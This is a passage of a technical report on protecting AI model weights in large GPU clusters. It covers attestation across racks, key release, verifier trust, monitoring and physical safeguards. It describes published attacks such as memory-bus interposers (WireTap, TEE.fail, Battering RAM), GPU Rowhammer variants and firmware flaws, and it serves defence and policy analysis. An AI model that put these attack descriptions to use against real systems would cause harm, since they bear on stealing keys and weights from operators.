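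In a substitution attack, the attacker replaces a device or key that the verifier expects with a different one. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) describes a "mix-and-match" attack that combines substitution with forwarding. The attacker runs a confidential virtual machine on a server it physically controls, but forwards every request for the server's security chip (TPM) to an honest machine in a reputable cloud. The virtual machine's report and the TPM's report are both genuine, but they come from different machines, so no single server matches both.

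The main defence ties the report to the connection that will carry the data. The attested environment creates a key pair in its protected memory and puts a hash of the public key in its report. Intel's confidential virtual machines have a 64-byte field that can hold this hash. The other side then encrypts everything to that key. A relay can still forward the report, but it can't decrypt what follows unless the private key leaks. Using a new key for each session limits the damage from a leak.

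Reports about different parts of a machine must also be linked. Sending every part the same nonce proves only that they all answered the same request, not that they are in the same machine, since an attacker can pass one nonce to two machines. Rezabek and colleagues create a stronger link by having the virtual machine include a hash of the TPM's signing key in its own report. That key works only if the host started with the expected software, and the cloud provider certifies that the TPM is in its data centre. The prototype ran on Intel servers at Google Cloud.

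Finally, the verifier has to check how the parts fit together. *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car whose tyres each attest separately. A car with only three valid tyres isn't trustworthy, and a fifth tyre is acceptable only in the spare holder. For a cluster, the verifier can compare the connections that devices report with the operator's record of which device is in which slot. It should accept these reports only from devices that have already passed attestation, because a compromised switch could report false connections.

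Standards for combining proofs about single devices into trust in a whole cluster are at an early stage. The security section of IETF's *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (2026) was still empty in March 2026, and the August version contains only a note that the text has moved to the working group's wiki.

### From one accelerator to a server

The first link to establish is between an accelerator and its host CPU. Gu and colleagues describe a process for NVIDIA's H100 in which the verifier can run inside the host's confidential virtual machine. According to Alibaba Cloud, the driver in that virtual machine agrees on encryption keys with the accelerator over SPDM, and from then on only encrypted data crosses the PCIe connection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a Blackwell accelerator releases its session keys only after the attestation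 chain has passed.

A server with several accelerators has more links to check. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes a verifier for multi-accelerator Hopper servers:

1. It counts the accelerators and NVLink switches and confirms that each is set up for confidential computing.
2. It attests the accelerators.
3. If they pass, it attests the switches.
4. It compares the connections between them with the expected topology.
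5. It marks the accelerators as ready for work.

NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a run with eight accelerators and four switches. The tool used one nonce for the accelerators and another for the switches, so the nonces don't link the two groups and the topology check has to. Customers can't change the tool's policy files, which prevents them from weakening the rules but also from adding their own.

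In this Hopper mode, NVIDIA left the NVLink traffic between accelerators unencrypted to improve performance. A reply on the company's developer forum, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attacker could read this traffic, although equipment for decoding the proprietary protocol may be hard to get. Blackwell has encryption hardware that works at close to full link speed, according to another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

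NVIDIA supports encrypted NVLink between up to eight accelerators in its HGX B200 and B300 servers, and reports inference at up to 98% of unprotected speed. Training may lose more speed, since it often involves heavier traffic between accelerators.

### What the Vera Rubin NVL72 covers

The Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area from a server to a rack with 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs. The Grace CPUs in the Blackwell racks did not support confidential computing, but NVIDIA lists it as supported on the Vera CPU, so the rack's hosts can now be part of the protected environment.

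| Connection | Protection | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator to accelerator | NVLink encryption | 3.6 TB/s per accelerator |
| CPU to accelerator | Encryption on NVLink-C2C, a direct chip-to-chip link | 1.8 TB/s |
| PCIe devices | PCIe's own encryption and integrity checks | 0.256 TB/s per accelerator |
| Rack to rack | Separate network encryption | 0.1 TB/s |

Encrypted links also make substitution harder, because a device without the session keys can't take part in the traffic. The rack uses another standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), to bring individual devices into the protected environment.

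According to NVIDIA, customers can check the CPUs, accelerators, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload against reference values that NVIDIA supplies. This can only be partly true for the workload, because NVIDIA knows the correct hashes for its own software, but only the operator knows the correct hash for its training code. Code that passes this check could still send the weights to the wrong place.

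Customers can use NVIDIA's online verifier, rely on cached results, or work without an outside connection, but the last two options may miss a recent revocation.

The topology can change during a job. NVIDIA designed the rack so that technicians can replace trays while the rest keeps working and traffic can route around a missing part. A record of the topology from the start of the job may therefore be wrong an hour later. The operator must decide in advance whether 68 working accelerators are acceptable, and a replacement tray should pass every check before it receives any keys.

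In June 2026, two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), named three problems that the industry still has to solve:

- Makers implement attestation inconsistently, so a verifier may need special handling for each type of device.
- Standards for attestation policies have gaps. Two operators may therefore have no common way to write down which configurations they accept.
- Separate components need a secure binding into larger trusted systems to prevent relay and substitution attacks.

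The last item is notable because NVIDIA itself designs the rack's CPUs, accelerators and switches. An operator that combines parts from several makers will probably find binding harder. The other problems affect ordinary users too. VentureBeat cites a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC in which 84% of respondents reported challenges validating attestation.

### Beyond the rack

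A job on 10,000 accelerators needs 139 of these racks. Even if each rack is a single trusted system, something still has to connect the 139 systems to each other, to storage, and to the scheduler. Nertney and Gilson's talk covered NVIDIA's multi-node solution for confidential computing, so NVIDIA is working on at least part of this problem.

*C8s* (2026) presents a confidential version of Kubernetes, the widely used software for managing clusters. Each server combines its CPU and accelerator evidence in one report, and a central service checks both. Connections between servers then use attestation to authenticate the machine at the other end, so a machine can't join just by having the right network address.

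These connections suit ordinary traffic between programs. Gradients usually bypass the operating system when they travel between racks, so they need encryption in the network hardware. NVIDIA offers this through its DOCA software platform at up to 800 gigabits per second, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. An operator has to confirm that this encryption is on for every path between racks and that its keys go only to attested network cards. Otherwise, someone could read the weights from a cable between racks even if they are encrypted throughout each rack.

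### Which machines get the keys?

The usual way to enforce attestation is to keep the model's weights encrypted and give the decryption key only to machines that pass. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group, describes this approach in its response to the UK government's call for information. The model's owner keeps the key in a hardware security module, a separate device for protecting keys, and releases it only if the attested hardware and software match an approved policy.

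To prevent relay attacks, the key service should encrypt the key it sends with the public key in the attestation report. For a training job, it should also evaluate the servers as a group. If each server handles a complete copy of the weights at some point, a thief can steal them through one unprotected server among 1,250. The service can't take a key back once a machine has it, so keys should expire quickly and each new checkpoint should have its own key.

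The policy has to cover a lot. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists what operators should record for an example server that runs models on eight accelerators, including the server model, CPU firmware and security mode, accelerator count and topology, host software, a hash of the virtual machine's image, driver version and network rules. Responsibility is split among the server maker, NVIDIA, the platform operator, the model provider and the party that controls the keys. If one of them changes something without telling the others, good machines may fail the check, or the policy may keep accepting something it should reject.

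Approving components one by one isn't enough, because components that are safe separately, such as an old accelerator driver and new CPU firmware, might not be safe together. If ten components each have two approved versions, for example during an update, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible combinations, and nobody is likely to have tested most of them. It is simpler to approve a few complete configurations and reject everything else, although updates then need more coordination.

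NVIDIA's template calls for positive and negative tests, but its example includes only positive ones: the machine starts, attestation succeeds, the service releases a test key and the model answers requests. An operator should also test with a swapped accelerator, a relayed report and an unapproved image, and confirm that the service withholds the key each time.

### What happens with 100,000 checks?

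Suppose each of the 10,000 accelerators depends on ten attested components, counting its share of CPUs, switches and network cards. The verifier then has to make *M* = 100,000 checks before the job can start. If each check wrongly fails with probability *q*, and the failures are independent, the chance that everything passes is:

P = (1 − *q*)<sup>*M*</sup>

With one false failure per 100,000 checks, P is about 37%. Nearly two starts in three would fail even though every component was good.

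Spare capacity makes a large difference. If the accelerators are in 1,250 servers of eight and the operator has three extra servers ready, the job can start as long as no more than three servers fail.

| False failures per check | Expected false failures | Chance that everything passes | Chance of starting with three spare servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 98% |
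| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 90% | Over 99.99% |

Keeping three servers with a total of 24 accelerators idle costs about $1,700 a day at the $3 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier. If the operator had to exclude a whole 72-accelerator rack after each failure, three spare racks would cost about $15,600 a day. Being able to isolate a single tray therefore saves money.

Quarantining machines that fail their checks reduces capacity. It also means that an attacker who can trigger failures could remove enough machines to stop the job, without breaking into anything else. The operator can't hand out keys in advance either, because it doesn't know exactly which machines will take part until the checks finish.

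Retries take fewer resources. If every false failure came from a brief fault, such as a lost message, one retry would reduce the false-failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion, and the job would almost always start. If half the failures had lasting causes, such as a missing reference value, retries would raise the chance of a clean pass to only about 61%.

Retrying a failed check also helps separate faults from attacks. Assume there is a 1% chance that one of the 10,000 accelerators has been altered in a way the check always detects. If each start also produces one false failure on average, about 1% of failures would come from an altered accelerator. If a retry cleared 99% of the false failures, about half of the remaining failures would be real.

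Letting a device retry a failed check gives an attacker time to restore the approved firmware before the next request. The operator should save the evidence from the first failure, allow few retries, and investigate any device that repeatedly fails once and then passes.

Neither retries nor spares help much when failures have a common cause. An expired certificate or a fault in the maker's online service could make all 10,000 accelerators fail the check at once. The operator should decide in advance whether it would then stop or proceed without the check. Intel's verifier accepts up to eight accelerators per request, so even a normal start would need at least 1,250 requests.

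### Who checks the verifier?

A compromised verifier can approve any machine, so an attacker who controls it doesn't need to forge reports. It can also halt the cluster by rejecting every machine. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, considers systems in which several verifiers share the work, because one verifier may not be able to evaluate every component and a manufacturer may not want to give its reference values to another company.

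In one arrangement, a lead verifier sends each piece of evidence to a specialist verifier and combines the results. Deshpande and colleagues call a compromised lead verifier a single point of failure and require operators to harden it. In another, verifiers pass the evidence along a chain, and any compromised verifier could insert a false result.

Splitting the work in these ways doesn't reduce the trust that each verifier needs. If five verifiers each check a different component, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised, there is a 4.9% chance that at least one is. Security improves when several verifiers check the same evidence. If the key service needs approval from two out of three, an attacker has to compromise two, which has about a 0.03% chance of happening. The job can also continue if one verifier goes offline.

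That figure assumes the verifiers fail independently, which is hard to arrange. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) spreads the work over several validators so that no single party can manipulate the results. But the validators forward the evidence to a key service for verification with Intel and NVIDIA, so an error in that verification could affect them all. Three verifiers that use the same reference values from NVIDIA would also all accept a malicious firmware release that NVIDIA approved.

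A verifier could also record its policies, reference values and results in a public log that allows new entries but reveals any change to old ones. Outsiders could then repeat the comparison and catch a verifier that had approved the wrong firmware. If the log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, a reader needs only 17 hashes, or 544 bytes, to confirm that a particular result is among 100,000 entries. Apple's ledger of Google hardware, described earlier, applies the same principle to a list of machines.

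A log reveals a bad decision only after the verifier has made it, which may be too late to prevent the theft of model weights. It also works only if somebody reads it, and readers have to compare copies in case the log's owner shows them different versions. Companies that train models may not want to publish the size and configuration of their clusters. They could publish only hashes and give the full entries to an auditor, but then the public has to trust the auditor.

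### Would cameras and access records help?

In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed extending attestation from separate devices to the entire data centre. The proposal would combine attestation with verifiable access controls and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could access. A company could then prove to a customer or regulator how it runs its data centre, ideally without revealing the model's weights or all of its code.

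The proposal addresses a gap that cryptography leaves open. Commercial confidential computing doesn't claim to protect against active physical attacks, and an ordinary attestation report doesn't show whether the device is somewhere safe from them. Rezabek and colleagues trust the cloud provider to protect its building and not to tamper with its own servers. An AI company that owns its data centre would be vouching for itself, so independent evidence would be more useful to outsiders.

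How much the cameras and records add depends on the attack:

| Attack | Device reports alone | With cameras and access records |
|---|---|---|
| A remote intruder changes firmware | Detectable if the measurements cover it | Little added |
| A technician swaps in another genuine accelerator | Detectable by comparing identities with the inventory | Shows who opened the rack and when |
| A technician attaches a probe to a server | May leave no trace | Possibly visible, with a clear view of the work |
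| The operator relays reports from another site | Detectable only with secure binding | Shows that a rack exists, but not that the job runs on it |
| A supplier alters a chip before delivery | May leave no trace | Nothing added |

The records are most useful when somebody compares them with the device reports. If an accelerator goes offline at 2:10 and returns at 2:40, the door log should show an authorised visit and the video should show the expected repair. A visit without a repair order, or a new device identity without a visit, is a reason to withhold keys. The comparison requires accurate clocks and a reliable record of which camera covers which rack.

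Cameras also need protection. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, a study that Aarne mentored, Ruiloba Portilla (2025) notes that inspectors would have to check cameras on site and that sophisticated attackers could still get around them. Ruiloba Portilla favours combining largely independent methods because each has weaknesses. Camera footage, the door log and the inventory are not independent records if the same insider controls all three.

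Aarne acknowledges that the proposal still needs research and precise standards. How outsiders would see the video also needs to be settled. With one camera per rack at an assumed 4 megabits per second, 139 racks would send out about 70 megabytes every second. An intruder who could hide data in that stream could steal a terabyte of weights in about four hours, defeating the bandwidth limits that the SL5 draft requires. It would be safer to keep the footage on site, let inspectors watch it there, and send out only small hashes that reveal any later editing.

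## How well do the protections stand up to attack?

In autumn 2025, two groups of academic researchers published three attacks on the encrypted memory of server CPUs. They used equipment costing between $50 and $1,000 to recover keys for proving that a CPU is genuine. One group then made AI workloads pass NVIDIA's attestation while running without protection.

### Tapping the memory link

In confidential mode, a server CPU encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules, to prevent anyone who taps the connection from reading it. On current server CPUs, the encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always looks the same once encrypted. An observer can't decrypt the value but can recognise when it appears again, and the pattern of repeats can reveal a private key.

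Two of the attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, exploit this weakness by recording the traffic with an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. The third attack, Battering RAM, uses an interposer to alter the address signals so that two addresses lead to the same memory, which lets the attacker's software reach protected data. Intel and AMD had added start-up checks against an earlier attack of this kind. According to the conference abstract reposted by cysecstream (2026), Battering RAM gets past these checks because it acts while the server is running.

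The targets include Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | Result | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Recovered an attestation key | Out of scope, no fix |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | Recovered Intel's provisioning key and bypassed AMD's attestation | Out of scope, no fix for the CPUs tested |
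| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Recovered Intel's provisioning key and, on AMD, a signing key used by other software | Out of scope, no fix |

All three attacks require physical access to the server and control of its host software. TEE.fail takes three minutes according to an article quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), or about 15 according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Either would fit into an ordinary maintenance visit, and KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says attackers could gain access through maintenance staff.

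Equipment that can observe memory traffic has only recently become cheap to build. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, cite an earlier estimate of $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

AMD's newest server CPUs can hide encrypted memory from the host's software, but this didn't help, because the interposer reads the memory link directly. On AMD, Chuang and colleagues describe recovering a key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. This is serious for the key's owner, but it doesn't let an attacker forge AMD's attestation reports. Some summaries, including Unmitigated Risk's timeline, go further than the paper and credit TEE.fail with extracting AMD's attestation keys as well as Intel's.

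### What a stolen CPU key does to an accelerator's report

Intel certifies a provisioning key for each CPU, and that key certifies the keys that sign the CPU's reports. Anyone who extracts the provisioning key can forge a report with any measurements. TEE.fail forged one with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

With a forged CPU report, Chuang and colleagues could present a genuine accelerator report from a different computer as their own, without extracting a key from an NVIDIA accelerator. This worked because the verifier relies on the CPU's report to establish that the accelerator belongs to a protected machine. They demonstrated the attack on a tool for hosting programming notebooks and on an interface to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection.

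The defence against relay attacks described earlier, which encrypts secrets with the public key in the attestation report, fails here too. An attacker who can forge the report can put their own public key in it, and the key service would then send them the key for the model weights.

A second experiment shows the danger of sharing one key among many computers. Secret Network, a blockchain that runs confidential programs, gives all its validating computers the same master key. Chuang and colleagues tapped one of these computers and obtained the key to the whole network. A training cluster whose servers all hold the same long-lived checkpoint key would have a similar weakness.

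The interposers in these experiments fit into memory slots. An accelerator's HBM is in the same package as the processor and has no slot, so tapping it would probably take much more specialised work. The host CPU is the easier target, and NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on it for their isolation.

### What the makers fixed

Intel did not assign the attacks a CVE, the standard identifier for a security vulnerability. Intel (2025) explains that its server memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no protection against altered or replayed data. The company maintained this position in its *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists three newer generations of Xeon processors as affected. Intel also told the researchers that an update cannot change the encryption hardware in existing CPUs.

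AMD plans no fix either, according to its notices *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. But in December 2025 it began releasing corrected firmware for a different flaw, which could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor of an AMD server chip. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes this attack as outside the threat model too. Whether a flaw gets fixed therefore depends partly on the scope of the threat model and partly on whether firmware can fix it.

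### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer attacks need no physical access. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows of cells, and reading one row very rapidly can disturb the neighbouring rows enough to turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Researchers had known about the effect in ordinary server memory for over a decade when a University of Toronto team demonstrated the attack on an NVIDIA GPU in July 2025 (*GPUHammer*, 2025). An attacker only has to run code on the GPU, so the equipment costs no more than renting time on one.

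The team found eight flipped bits in the four memory banks it tested on an RTX A6000, a workstation card. SecurityWeek reported that a single flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. One bit among billions can do this because some bits change a weight far more than others. In the common 16-bit number format, changing the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which can outweigh every other value in the calculation.

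NVIDIA advised customers to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. On these cards, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow work by up to 10%. All eight flips in the 2025 experiment were single-bit errors, which ECC can repair.

Attacks improved quickly. In the table, an IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach.

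| Attack | Flipped bits per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Took over the host with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Took over the host with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Took over the host with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Took over the host with ECC on |

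*GPUBreach* (2026) presents an attack that got around the IOMMU, which should stop a compromised GPU from reaching the rest of the computer. The paper calls for re-evaluating how much the host's GPU driver trusts the GPU.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then overcame ECC by producing so many flips that some landed in the same block. If *F* flips fall at random among the *W* blocks of a memory bank, the expected number of pairs that share a block is roughly:

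pairs ≈ *F*<sup>2</sup> / 2*W*

Doubling the number of flips therefore quadruples the number of pairs. For GDDRHammer, the formula predicts about 0.2 pairs across a 48-gigabyte A6000, so ECC would normally catch every flip. For GPUThor on the related A5000, it predicts about 265 pairs in the four banks tested. The researchers found 306, plus two blocks with three flipped bits each. ECC can miss three flips in a block or "correct" the block to a wrong value.

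With ECC on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system. After nine such errors in one bank, the card flags itself as defective, and the researchers could make this happen to their A6000 within 18 hours. They could also take control of the host. After about four days of preparation, gaining access to arbitrary memory took less than two minutes.

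Training accelerators have so far fared better because they use HBM. Lin and colleagues found no flips on the HBM cards they tested, nor on newer cards with GDDR6, the type of memory in the A6000. NVIDIA reported none on HBM2e, according to TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. GPUThor therefore doesn't demonstrate an attack on a modern training cluster. But the number of flips on the same A6000 rose about 7,000-fold in little more than a year, so a negative result from 2026 may not hold for the ten years that some chips stay in use. Lin and colleagues also point out that NVIDIA's A100, which has HBM, uses the same class of ECC. That ECC will not stop an attacker who finds a way to cause enough flips in the A100's memory.

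After the GPUThor attack, NVIDIA recommended ECC, an IOMMU, monitoring of error counts and limits on untrusted workloads, according to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*. Monitoring is worthwhile because the attack causes many correctable errors first, but the error counter on these GPUs becomes unreliable after a few thousand. Lasting remedies, such as stronger ECC or memory chips that count how often each row is read, require new hardware.

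An operator that trains only its own models on its own cluster can limit who runs code there. This is harder when researchers, contractors and AI agents all submit jobs, and hardest when unrelated customers share a GPU.

### Side channels and firmware flaws

Side channels, which are indirect signals such as timing, can also leak data. Lin and colleagues cite GPU side channels that leaked model parameters, as well as attacks that recovered model outputs from memory the previous user had not cleared. They also cite Gu and colleagues' finding that communication between CPU and GPU can leak data in NVIDIA's confidential mode. None of the GPU attacks they list broke an accelerator's root of trust. That is mildly reassuring, but makers publish so little about these parts that outsiders have had limited opportunity to test them.

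More is publicly known about CPUs. *Unmitigated Risk*'s timeline includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by watching how encrypted memory changed. Another attack, TDXRay, lets a malicious host trace which parts of memory an Intel confidential virtual machine uses. In a document also titled *TDXRay*, AMD classes these techniques as known and out of scope for its own products, and recommends that software developers write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets.

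Some flaws fall within the makers' own threat models. Tom's Hardware describes an attack called Fabricked, in which a malicious host can read the memory of an AMD confidential virtual machine and forge its attestation reports. The server's start-up firmware was supposed to lock the settings that route memory traffic, but an altered version could leave them unlocked. AMD explicitly treats that firmware as untrusted because the cloud provider controls it. An intruder could try to install altered firmware through a compromised management controller, without entering the building.

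In February 2025, Google reported that AMD CPUs used an insecure hash when checking signatures on microcode, the lowest level of a processor's instructions. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode beneath a confidential virtual machine, and physically guarding the hardware would not have prevented this.

### Are physical attacks the building's job?

Intel and AMD design confidential computing mainly to withstand an attacker who controls the host's software. They exclude physical attacks, leaving those to the data centre's guards, locks and procedures. This exclusion also has an engineering reason. Intel's earlier design for personal computers had stronger memory protection, but it covered at most 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues attribute the server design's weaker protection to Intel's goal of covering up to a terabyte.

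Critics reply that customers buy this technology because they don't want to trust the people who run the building. SecurityWeek notes that it is meant partly to protect against malicious insiders, and an operator's technicians are insiders. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that the security researcher HD Moore objects to the exclusion, and describes assurances from service providers that could mislead customers.

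The makers' argument fits a company that trains models on its own hardware in its own guarded data centre. Such a company uses confidential computing mainly to contain a remote intruder who has taken over the host, and that intruder can't install an interposer. The company still has to supervise its technicians, which it has the power to do.

The makers' argument works for a company that rents a cluster only if the cloud provider's physical security is good and the company has some evidence of this. Confidential computing still makes theft harder for the provider's administrators, who work remotely, than for the few people with access to the racks.

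The critics are clearly right about networks that let anyone connect a machine from anywhere, because these networks have no trusted building. They are also right about inspections under an AI treaty, where the operator is the party under suspicion, and about suppliers, because a guarded data centre can't prevent tampering that happens before the hardware arrives.

Key theft threatens even a well-guarded cluster, because an attacker can buy a CPU of an accepted model and extract its key without entering the victim's building. They can then use the key to forge reports that appear to come from a genuine machine. Building security protects the data on the cluster's own servers, but it doesn't help a verifier determine where a report came from.

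The verifier can largely close this gap by accepting only CPUs on the operator's own list. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adding such lists or checks that a machine is in a reputable cloud. Intel similarly suggests that owners identify the certificates of the platforms they control. An operator with a good enrolment inventory already has most of the information it needs, so this is probably the easiest remedy available now. It fails if someone extracts the key of a CPU on the list.

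### Memory protection with integrity and freshness

Better memory encryption would have to make repeated values look different each time, detect any alteration, and reject an old value that an attacker has recorded and put back (a property called freshness).

Intel already offers an integrity mode on its 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. It adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, in which an interposer redirects memory addresses, but it doesn't prevent the passive reading used in WireTap and TEE.fail.

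Checking freshness takes a lot of work because the processor has to keep a record of the latest version of every block. One method arranges the records in a tree, with only the top stored safely inside the chip. If each record covers eight records below it and each block of data is 64 bytes, checking a block takes up to eight steps for 512 megabytes of memory and up to 12 for a terabyte. The larger tree is also too big for the processor's fast internal storage, so more of these steps require a slow read from memory.

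Personal computers have had this kind of protection, so the principle is mature. According to Chuang and colleagues, a server version that combines strong protection with large memory still needs research and would be available only in new CPUs.

### Enclosures that react to tampering

An enclosure around the hardware could prevent an attacker from attaching a probe. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* examines such enclosures for FlexHEG, a proposed system that would let AI developers prove how they use their accelerators without revealing their methods. It distinguishes tamper-evident enclosures, which show signs of tampering that an inspector can find, from tamper-responding ones, which react to tampering immediately.

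A tamper-responding enclosure might contain a fine mesh of conductors. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, and the device then erases its keys or permanently disables the accelerator. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. Erasing keys and data may be enough to protect model weights. Disabling the accelerator matters more for a treaty, where the owner might otherwise remove the controls and keep using the accelerator.

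The FlexHEG study counted four such small devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. According to the study, states could probably still defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is difficult to estimate.

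Accelerators are much harder to enclose than these products. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the barrier without leaving a way in for a probe. Maintenance is also a problem. If 5% of accelerators fail in a year, a sealed rack of 72 has only a 2.5% chance of going that year without a failure, compared with 66% for a sealed server of eight. The operator would have to put spares inside the enclosure or open it regularly, and each opening would give an attacker an opportunity.

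If false alarms destroyed one in every 10,000 accelerators each year, a fleet of 100,000 could lose $300,000 worth of hardware annually, at the $30,000 per accelerator assumed earlier. A saboteur might also trigger the response deliberately, so erasing keys is usually safer than destroying chips.

The study estimated in 2025 that a major programme to develop FlexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million. Adapting existing tamper-evident methods to accelerators would be a much smaller part of that, taking 2 to 10 person-years, and the study aimed for a design that operators could deploy within one to three years. Protection built into the chips would take longer. The new chips could replace the old ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a maker starts work.

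### Guarded rooms and shielded racks

Thiergart and colleagues base the physical part of their SL5 draft on ICD 705, the construction standard for rooms in which US agencies handle highly sensitive intelligence. It calls for entrances that admit one person at a time, plus shielding and power filters that block stray electronic signals. Systems that process protected weights would also have shielded racks built to a National Security Agency specification. Even staff with the highest internal clearance would have to work in pairs.

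These measures address different attacks. Shielding makes it harder to pick up signals from a distance but doesn't protect against an interposer inside the rack. The two-person rule makes an interposer harder to install, because a technician would need an accomplice or a colleague who isn't paying attention.

Government agencies have long experience with such rooms, so this is the most mature of the physical remedies. Using them for large AI data centres is newer, and the SL5 draft says ICD 705 may need updating for that purpose. Construction also has to start years in advance. The draft also calls for tamper protection around the accelerator's cores and memory, where data is unencrypted, so it doesn't treat the building as sufficient.

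## How is a running cluster kept in a known state?

A machine that passes every check at enrolment may fail them a month later. Technicians install updates and change settings, and an intruder may do the same. A machine can also become unsafe without changing, because researchers keep finding flaws in firmware that operators have already approved.

One recent flaw is in EDK2, open-source code that virtually all major server makers use in their start-up firmware (UEFI). Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, reports that the flaw lets an attacker run code during start-up on servers with certain network-boot settings, which are common in data centres. The attacker has only a few moments to act and must tune the attack to the hardware. On the day the flaw was announced, the affected servers still produced the measurements their operators expected.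 Operators therefore have to keep updating the list of firmware they accept, as well as checking machines against it.

### Checking machines while they work

In repeated attestation, the verifier requests a fresh report from each device at regular intervals and compares it with the current policy. With daily checks, a detectable change goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average and 24 at most. In 24 hours, an intruder sending out one megabyte per second could take 86 gigabytes, which is a small part of a frontier model's weights. At the same rate, the intruder could take a key in less than a second.

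More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. In the earlier example, where a round of 100,000 checks produces one false failure on average, daily rounds produce about one a day and hourly rounds about 24. For devices that measure their firmware only as it loads, the operator can get fresh measurements without an extra restart whenever a fault has already forced one.

If a device fails a check during a job, the scheduler can replace its server with a spare. Guo and Tomlinson describe dynamic replay, in which the remaining machines recompute only the part of a training step that the lost machine was working on. This avoids restarting the whole job from a checkpoint.

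Dynamic replay is enough for a broken device, but not for one that an attacker may have altered. The accelerators combine their gradients at every step, so the suspect device's results have already affected every copy of the model. To undo this, the operator has to return to a checkpoint saved before the device last passed its check. With daily checks, that could lose a day's work on 10,000 accelerators, worth $720,000 at the $3 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier. With hourly checks, the loss would be about $30,000.

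Most failures will be false alarms, so rolling back automatically makes little sense. The operator can remove the server, let the job continue and keep the older checkpoints until staff have found the cause. The operator should also change the checkpoint keys right away, because the removed server still has the old ones.

### What Fleet Intelligence monitors

NVIDIA offers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, free of charge, to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs. The customer installs a small open-source program, or agent, on each host. According to NVIDIA, the agent sends data to a cloud service that tracks:

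- power use and temperature
- how busy the GPUs, their memory and their links are
- memory errors and other signs of failing parts
- whether drivers, firmware and settings are the same across the fleet

The service also attests GPUs once a day or on demand, using NVIDIA's online verifier, but only Blackwell and Vera Rubin models. Fleet Intelligence monitors the older Hopper generation but doesn't attest it, although other NVIDIA tools can do so.

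The agent is read-only, so it can't quarantine a GPU that fails. Unless the operator connects the results to its scheduler or key service, the failure only appears on a dashboard. An intruder who controls the host could also falsify the agent's temperature and error readings, though not the GPU's signed report. Because the service runs in NVIDIA's cloud, it doesn't suit the completely isolated network that SL5 requires. NVIDIA describes the service as optional and denies that its GPUs contain tracking hardware or kill switches.

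### The computer that controls the server

A server's BMC has its own processor, memory, storage, operating system and user accounts. It starts as soon as the server is plugged in, before any of the host's firmware runs. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) shows that one BMC login can give control of the server's power, updates, keyboard and screen, and of the disk image it boots from. Security software on the host can't detect any of this.

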